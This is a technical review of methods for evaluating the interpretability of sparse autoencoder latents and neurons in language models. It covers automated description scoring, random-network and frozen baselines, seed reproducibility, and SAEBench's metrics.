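Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI for ordinary neurons. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An explainer model, GPT-4, receives texts marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, sees only the description and a new text, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

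r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²),

where ā and s̄ are the means. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4. If the description covers only the stronger case, the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is then 56/√(51.2 × 80), or 0.875. The simulator missed one of the two active tokens and still scored well, because large activations dominate the sum.

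According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave the explainer the 20 on which the neuron was most active, because this worked better than random texts. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict when scoring a description. The researchers therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mixture of the most activating texts and random ones. They checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, to rule out descriptions that predicted well through a code people could not read.

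Most scores were low, and the average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these neurons as "not very interesting" in its summary. Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to describe by repeatedly describing a direction and adjusting it to raise the score. These directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. A high score for such a direction did not show that GPT-2 used it.

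Polysemantic neurons are hard to describe briefly, so comparing them with sparse autoencoder latents was an obvious test of the score. Latents scored much higher than neurons, even when researchers made the neurons sparser by counting only the most active ones on each token. This result matched what people saw when they read the examples.

### Sorting texts instead of predicting numbers

Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reasoned that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so a good description mainly needs to separate the texts that activate it from those that don't. In their detection score, a judge model reads the description and several short texts, and decides for each text whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In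 a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. The team estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 or $18,700 by simulation, depending on the version.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, tested each latent on 100 texts, 50 that activate it (five from each of ten bands of activation strength) and 50 that do not. If the judge accepts 40 of the activating texts and rejects 35 of the others, its accuracy is 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Across four models with up to 2 billion parameters, sparse autoencoders averaged between 67% and 76% on detection and between 72% and 81% on fuzzing. Their simulation scores were between 0.28 and 0.35. Skip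 transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its output, reached 79% to 84% on detection. The researchers recommended skip transcoders over autoencoders trained on the outputs of those layers because the transcoders scored higher and disturbed the model's predictions less.

The scores depend on the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 for real descriptions and 0.51 for randomly assigned ones. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. This supports using a model in place of a person to match descriptions to texts, but it doesn't show that a good match helps anyone understand the network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025)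 found similar fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks.

Detection can also be too easy, because the inactive texts are random. EleutherAI, the research group behind both of Paulo's papers, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but a judge using it would still classify nearly all 100 texts correctly, because few random texts contain "stop". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues suggested drawing harder counterexamples from latents with similar directions.

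What a score means also depends on the mix of texts in the test set. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 texts per latent, of which ten are random and four activate the latent. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score 71% on these texts and 50% on a balanced set. An accuracy of 75% is therefore much less impressive on SAEBench than on a balanced set.

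Detection and fuzzing scores can also conflict for the same latent. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues describe a latent that scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Its description was about verbs that link a subject to further information. The judge recognised a marked "is" as the right kind of word, but could not tell from the description which texts would activate the latent. The researchers recommend computing more than one score.

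### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Researchers usually score a whole dictionary by averaging over a sample of latents with equal weight. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind argued that the average should instead weight each latent by how often it is active. Someone who examines a typical token sees the latents that are active on it, so they encounter a frequently active latent far more often than a rare one.

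They made the point with an extreme case, a dictionary in which most latents detect specific word pairs and a small remainder does all the reconstruction. Suppose that 9,000 word-pair latents each score 0.95 and are active on 0.01% of tokens, while 1,000 dense latents score 0.5 and are active on half of all tokens. The ordinary average is

(9,000 × 0.95 + 1,000 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.905.

If f_i is the frequency of latent i and s_i its score, the weighted average is

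Σ f_i s_i / Σ f_i = (0.9 × 0.95 + 500 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.50,

where 0.9 and 500 are the numbers of word-pair and dense latents active on an average token. A dictionary with an excellent average would leave a reader with about 500 latents per token whose descriptions are no better than guesses.

The problem in this imaginary dictionary would be easy to spot from its L0 of about 501. A milder version is harder to notice. If 79 of 131,072 latents (0.06%) are each active on a tenth of tokens, their scores barely affect the ordinary average. But about eight of them are active on a typical token, so if L0 is 50, they make up roughly a sixth of the latents a reader sees there.

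Smith and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs, each with 131,072 latents, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. There was no clear pattern in the ordinary averages, but the weighted averages showed that nearly all the autoencoders became less interpretable as L0 rose. Within each autoencoder, frequently active latents tended to be harder to interpret than rare ones.

The usual penalty on L0 does not discourage dense latents because it depends only on the sum of the latents' activation frequencies. Ten latents active on 1% of tokens incur the same penalty as one active on 10%. The DeepMind researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which penalizes the single dense latent ten times as much as the other ten together. The new penalty largely removed latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens, and made reconstruction slightly worse. The weighted interpretability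 score usually rose or stayed about the same.

The DeepMind researchers were unsure whether this was an improvement, because training might only have split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to read. A commenter on their post suggested that the dense latents might together represent a common feature that needs several dimensions. Splitting them would then raise the score while making the dictionary match the model's representations less closely. The researchers agreed that this was plausible.

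### Descriptions of only the strongest activations

Before anyone automated the process, researchers knew that the examples that activate a unit most strongly could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that a neuron in the language model BERT, or a direction that combines many neurons, could seem to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. They traced this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data. An ordinary text collection contains only a narrow range of possible sentences, so the strongest examples in it can share a theme that would disappear in another collection. The researchers advised others to test their hypotheses on several datasets.

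Automated descriptions can be too narrow if the explainer sees only the strongest activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues described the same latents from their strongest examples and again from examples across the whole activation range. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The wider sample showed that the latent also responded to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character. When the researchers tested both descriptions across the whole range, the narrow one scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93. A test on only the strongest activations would have missed this difference.

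Sampling more widely doesn't always help. For a latent that responded to descriptions of food, the explainer wrote a clear description from the strongest examples, with a detection score of 0.89. From the wider sample, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Some latents may have a clear meaning only when they are strongly active, so a single description has to cover either the clear part or the whole range.

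Many evaluations still concentrate on strong activations. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a study of image models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that most tests of neuron descriptions check only whether the description fits the inputs that activate the neuron most. SAEBench also favors strong activations, because two of its four activating texts are the strongest available and it samples the other two in proportion to their activation.

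*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a test that needs no written description of the latent. A judge model receives four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so researchers can check whether weakly activating texts still have something recognisable in common.

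### Latents that miss matching text

Even a test across the whole range starts from texts on which the latent is active, so it can miss texts that fit the description but leave the latent off. Suppose a latent described as "mentions of lying" is active on only half of the texts about lying. The test set contains 50 texts that activate the latent, all about lying, and 50 random texts. If one text in 1,000 mentions lying, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the random texts does. The judge will probably classify every text correctly, and the latent will get a perfect score. Someone who used the latent to monitor a chatbot would miss half of the texts about lying. Absorption produces gaps of this kind.

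Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. For the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4's scoring rated as best explained, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, which means the neuron was inactive in more than a third of the cases where the description predicted activity.

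Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure a latent's sensitivity by collecting 15 texts that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and asking a language model to write ten similar texts. Sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate the latent. They found that some interpretable latents had only moderate or low sensitivity. In early trials, they also gave the language model an automated description of the latent, and the new texts were then less likely to activate it. This suggests that the descriptions left out or distorted something that the examples conveyed. Low sensitivity doesn't always indicate a flaw in the latent, because the language model may have misunderstood the pattern.

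In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of latents, meaning how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared latents they called rare, which were active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, with latents active on at least half. As they enlarged the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and raised *k*, the number of latents allowed to be active at once, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of the most frequent latents stayed close to 1.

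They varied dictionary size and *k* separately to find out which change was responsible. Dictionary size made little difference, but raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a researcher who chose *k* by reconstruction error would have picked the setting with the least sensitive rare latents.

They attribute the loss to competition among latents for the *k* active places. Suppose *k* is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 3.1 and 3.0, so the first two are active. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 5, 3.0 and 3.1, the third latent replaces the second, although the second's score has hardly changed. With a larger *k*, the cutoff falls where many latents have nearly equal scores, so such swaps become more common. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out,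 compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. An extra training term that kept active latents ranked above their closest rivals raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction.

A latent that responds to a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues accept that some rare latents may encode specific wording. The fall with larger *k* is harder to explain this way, because the texts and paraphrases stayed the same.

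### Descriptions of inputs and effects on outputs

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether a description predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. In either case, the neuron would have the same description and score.

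Bills and colleagues had a measure that took the output into account. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. They then compared this with the change from replacing the activations with their average:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activations).

A score of 1 means that the predictions reproduce the neuron's effect exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. Computing this score took a lot of compute, so most of the reported scores are correlations, which were found to be a reasonable proxy.

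Huang, Geiger and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion when they intervened on the neurons. If a description is right about a neuron's role, changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept it describes, but they found that even the most confident descriptions had "little to no causal efficacy". The two results are compatible because the ablation score measures how much of a neuron's effect the description reproduces, however small that effect is, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the neuron for the concept. If many neurons share a concept, changing one may do very little, and the ablation score would not show this.

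Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed scoring descriptions of a latent's effect directly. They let the model write a continuation of a prompt normally, then write another while they alter the latent. A judge model reads each continuation, and they measure how probable it finds the description z:

S = average of [log p(z | altered text) − log p(z | normal text)].

If the log-probability of the description is −20 after the normal text and −14 after the altered text, the prompt contributes 6 to the average. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word regardless of the prompt, which would be easy to describe but of little interest. Researchers should therefore compare interventions that disturb the model's output by the same amount.

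One latent in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the latents tested, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, so a researcher who keeps only latents with high fuzzing scores will discard some whose effects on the output are easy to describe.

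## Sparse autoencoders tested against random weights

A latent can score high on detection or fuzzing without reflecting anything the language model learned in training. In 2018 researchers checked attribution methods by scrambling a network's weights, and the same idea applies here. A score that measures learned features should fall when the network has learned nothing.

### Networks that have learned nothing

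In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made three randomised versions of each model. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into the list of numbers the first layer receives. In the third, they used the weights that Pythia's developers saved before training. The researchers then trained a new TopK autoencoder for each layer they studied in each version of the model.

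They also ran a control in which the scores should fall sharply, giving every token in the trained model a new random embedding each time it occurred. The word "stop" then entered the network as a different list of numbers each time, so no latent could respond to it consistently.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and ran the fuzzing test. They report the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Pythia 6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Loss recovered was not useful for the comparison because a randomised model predicts the next token very badly, whether it runs on its own activations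 or on reconstructions of them.

The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Randomised versions of Pythia 70M had relatively low interpretability scores, which fits a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated trained from random one-layer models well. Work on networks trained on chess games had also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because its useful concepts need not be rare. In language, a rare word like "serendipitous" stands for one concept wherever it appears.

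One measure did separate the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens,

H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t,

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that is active only on "stop" has an H of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an H of ln 8, or about 2.08. In trained models H rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly detected one token or a few.

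This explains how the interpretability scores could be so similar. "The word 'stop'" correctly describes a latent that detects "stop", and a judge can use that description to predict the latent's activity almost perfectly. The score accurately measures how easily someone can describe a latent, but it doesn't distinguish a latent that detects a word from one that detects an idea. H doesn't measure abstraction either, because it was consistently high for the control, whose latents had nothing stable to respond to.

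### Why random networks look interpretable

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text already has sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose an input x equals Dz plus a little noise, where z is a long list of mostly negligible entries and the matrix D maps it to fewer dimensions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is (WD)z plus noise. The output still depends on the same sparse z, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover it.

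The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. The researchers fed a small random network data with a known sparse structure and plain Gaussian noise. Autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the structured inputs than the noise inputs, but the difference was small for the network's outputs. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method of representing words as lists of numbers, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network. The researchers left open which explanation matters more in real language models.

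On either explanation, the autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly. A random language model transforms its input, like the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, and an autoencoder can pick up the result. Heap and colleagues state that they do not claim autoencoders capture nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Their first version, in January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title presents the same finding as a limit of the scores, which is the better supported reading. They recommend randomised baselines as a routine check.

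### 3,200 known features

A test on real activations cannot show how many of a model's features an autoencoder has missed, because nobody has the full list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations that they had built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions f_i in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

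x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i,

where b_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. On average 20 features were present at once. They trained autoencoders with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the settings matched the data.

To check recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest latent direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They tested TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders and a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

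When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on active latents per token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Many such solutions exist because there are 3,200 directions to choose from and only 100 dimensions to cover. A set of 20 well-chosen directions can come fairly close to an activation even if they did not produce it.

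In the second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to about one in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 10% of features account for about 63% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the rare features.

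Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features occur together in patterns, while theirs were independent. They argue that realistic data could only be harder, and they ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. At 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The explained variances were 0.90, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.77. They stress that high explained variance went with poor recovery, which is true of the last three. But the four designs ranked in the same order on both measures. On this evidence, explained variance is useful for comparing autoencoders but doesn't reliably show whether any of them recovers the true features well.

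### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of random baseline. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. They built three restricted versions, limiting either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions:

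- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. Its activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns.

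They trained these alongside ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B and 73,728 latents for two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

The comparison used four measures. The first two were explained variance and a detection score for 200 latents. The third, sparse probing, picks the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent alone or on the best five. Guessing scores 0.5. The fourth, causal editing, uses a test called RAVEL. The researcher trains a mask to choose some latents, then copies their values from a sentence about Tokyo into the model's processing of a sentence about Paris. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the target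 fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Gemma, soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
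| Gemma, frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Gemma, frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Llama, fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Llama, soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Llama, frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| Llama, frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

Soft-frozen BatchTopK latents on Gemma averaged 0.88 on the detection score, and fully trained ones averaged 0.90. Soft-frozen autoencoders also reconstructed about as well as fully trained ReLU autoencoders. TopK had done well on the artificial data but had no such advantage here, and its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

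Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 on reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. This comparison favours the baselines, because no single baseline achieved all four figures. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. In the paper's significance tests, the trained autoencoders did better on reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each version had only three runs, so a difference that fails the test may still be real.

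The causal editing scores for Llama are weak evidence either way. One frozen JumpReLU autoencoder collapsed during training, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. An edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts intact. The Gemma results in the table are more informative, because the trained autoencoder scored 0.720 and the frozen decoder 0.554.

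### How random the soft-frozen baseline is

The claim that the scores cannot detect learning depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, which is the least random of the three and came closest to the trained autoencoder on reconstruction, interpretability and causal editing. The fully frozen versions lost between a third and nearly half of the explained variance on Gemma. The frozen decoder in the table also benefited from random directions that the researchers drew to match the overall spread of real activations. With directions spread evenly in space, its explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

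Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen limit is strict because a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given feature. They calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents starts close enough to a given feature to reach it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Almost certainly, then, no latent can line up exactly with a feature chosen in advance.

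A latent can still turn partway toward a feature. If u is its starting direction and t is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8u + 0.6t is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Small tilts can also add up across latents. Suppose 100 active latents each have a component of 0.31 along the same useful direction and are otherwise random. The useful components add to 31, but the random parts add to a vector of length only about 9.5 because they are nearly perpendicular to each other.

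The researchers also tested tighter limits on Gemma. At a limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18°, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the downstream scores held up, with probing at 0.637 and causal editing at 0.681. When the same kind of random directions were kept fixed, explained variance was 0.430 and causal editing 0.562. The 18° turn made most of the difference between a poor autoencoder and a fairly good one, so the directions were learning something useful within that limit.

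They tried this baseline because they had noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. After 10% of training, the directions' similarities to their starting values were concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training, meaning that the loss falls through small adjustments to a random start. This suggests that the soft-frozen version resembles an ordinary autoencoder stopped early, which should score nearly as well as a fully trained one.

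The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder baselines both train their encoders freely, so their good scores on these measures don't show that random activity patterns would do as well. The frozen-encoder baseline is the right test of that, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had a detection score above 0.7, while trained latents averaged 0.90. Its single-latent probing score on Gemma was 0.638, or 0.138 above guessing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.221 above guessing.

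Even so, 0.138 above guessing is a lot for latents whose responses are random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The language model's training may also contribute, since a random direction through its activations can pick up distinctions the model has learned. A frozen baseline can therefore measure how much the autoencoder's training added, but not whether the model contained anything to find.

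Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". The evidence supports that critique better than it supports their claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Autoencoders with heavily restricted parts can reach scores that researchers usually treat as success, so the margin over such baselines is what matters, and earlier papers on new designs generally did not report it. The researchers recommend training all three baselines with every new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and measuring the gap separately on each metric.

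### Different random starts

If an autoencoder's directions stay near their starting values, two autoencoders with different starting weights should learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) had already found such differences in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

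Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Two autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

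Some unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents had higher scores on average, but a single training run evidently misses many latents that people would find meaningful.

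ReLU and gated autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, so the changes that improve the trade-off curve tend to make the latents less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose attribute the incomplete overlap to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

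Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated what fraction of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match for each latent. The average was about 0.75. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

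Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to allow for their lower activity. Removing stable latents did much more damage. Most of what an autoencoder contributes to reconstruction and predictions therefore seems to be reproducible, at least at this scale. But a latent that is rarely active will have little effect on average, even if it matters a lot when it is active.

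Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space. Different runs may divide up this shared region differently, just as two pairs of axes can span the same plane without any axis in one pair lining up with an axis in the other. The region would then be a property of the language model, while the individual latents would depend on the random seed. When the researchers built new autoencoders from the latents that reappeared most often, they recovered nearly the usual explained variance after brief further training, so latents can be reproducible without much loss of reconstruction quality.

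Similar directions may also matter less than similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies report how many matched feature pairs pass a test of their effect on the output, as well as how many have similar directions. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, argues that agreement between runs should become a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

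### More data and the same scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether good scores at least go together with reproducible latents. They varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained four autoencoder designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each autoencoder with a reference trained on 500 million.

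Most scores came close to the reference early. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was 0.007 below the reference at 5 million activations and 0.002 below at 25 million. The interpretability score was 0.032 below at 5 million and 0.008 below at 25 million. Several other scores rose and fell with no clear trend, and some were better with fewer activations.

The latents themselves took much longer to stabilize. Using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared latent, Ghosh and colleagues found that the BatchTopK autoencoder shared 2.2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million activations, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. The ReLU autoencoder shared 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3%. Under a looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder pairings give a latent the same partner, BatchTopK already reached 66.6% at 5 million. But such partners could respond to quite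 different inputs. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

These figures may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders started from the same random weights. Autoencoders trained with different seeds as well as different amounts of data would probably have even less in common.

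Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on a fraction of the data converge on the same latents as the full run. Training must approach the best possible solution as data grows, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. The results on different seeds make both conditions doubtful in practice. They advise choosing the amount of data by purpose. Researchers who only need good reconstruction can use far less than is customary, but those who draw conclusions from individual latents should check that another run finds them too.

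## SAEBench and the 2026 audit of its metrics

Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was not the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, but new designs still competed mainly on that trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because they considered good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient, and argued that researchers should also evaluate autoencoders by properties that matter to the people who use them. SAEBench has eight measures, some of which test practical tasks, such as removing a bias from a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine them into a single score, because any weighting would have been arbitrary and could have hidden trade-offs between the measures.

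### The eight measures

Loss recovered and the detection version of the automated interpretability score were already in common use. The absorption score estimates how much of the information about a word's first letter comes from latents other than the ones that seem to represent that letter. In the unlearning test, researchers try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. They pick latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, set them to negative values whenever they activate, and measure how far the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology falls. They count only settings that barely change its accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as US history.

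Sparse probing, which Korznikov and colleagues also used, tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering concepts such as a person's profession, the language of a document and the sentiment of a review. A linear probe uses only the *k* most relevant latents, with each latent's activity averaged over the tokens of a text. High accuracy with *k* = 1 means that the autoencoder has something close to a dedicated latent for the concept, even though it was trained without labels.

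Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether latents can remove a bias from a classifier. In one version, the researcher trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The researcher trains a second probe to detect gender, finds the latents that contribute most to it, and sets them to zero. The biased classifier then has to classify a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses. The score is

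SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before),

where A_before and A_after are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained to detect profession without the bias. If these are 0.65, 0.74 and 0.95, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30.

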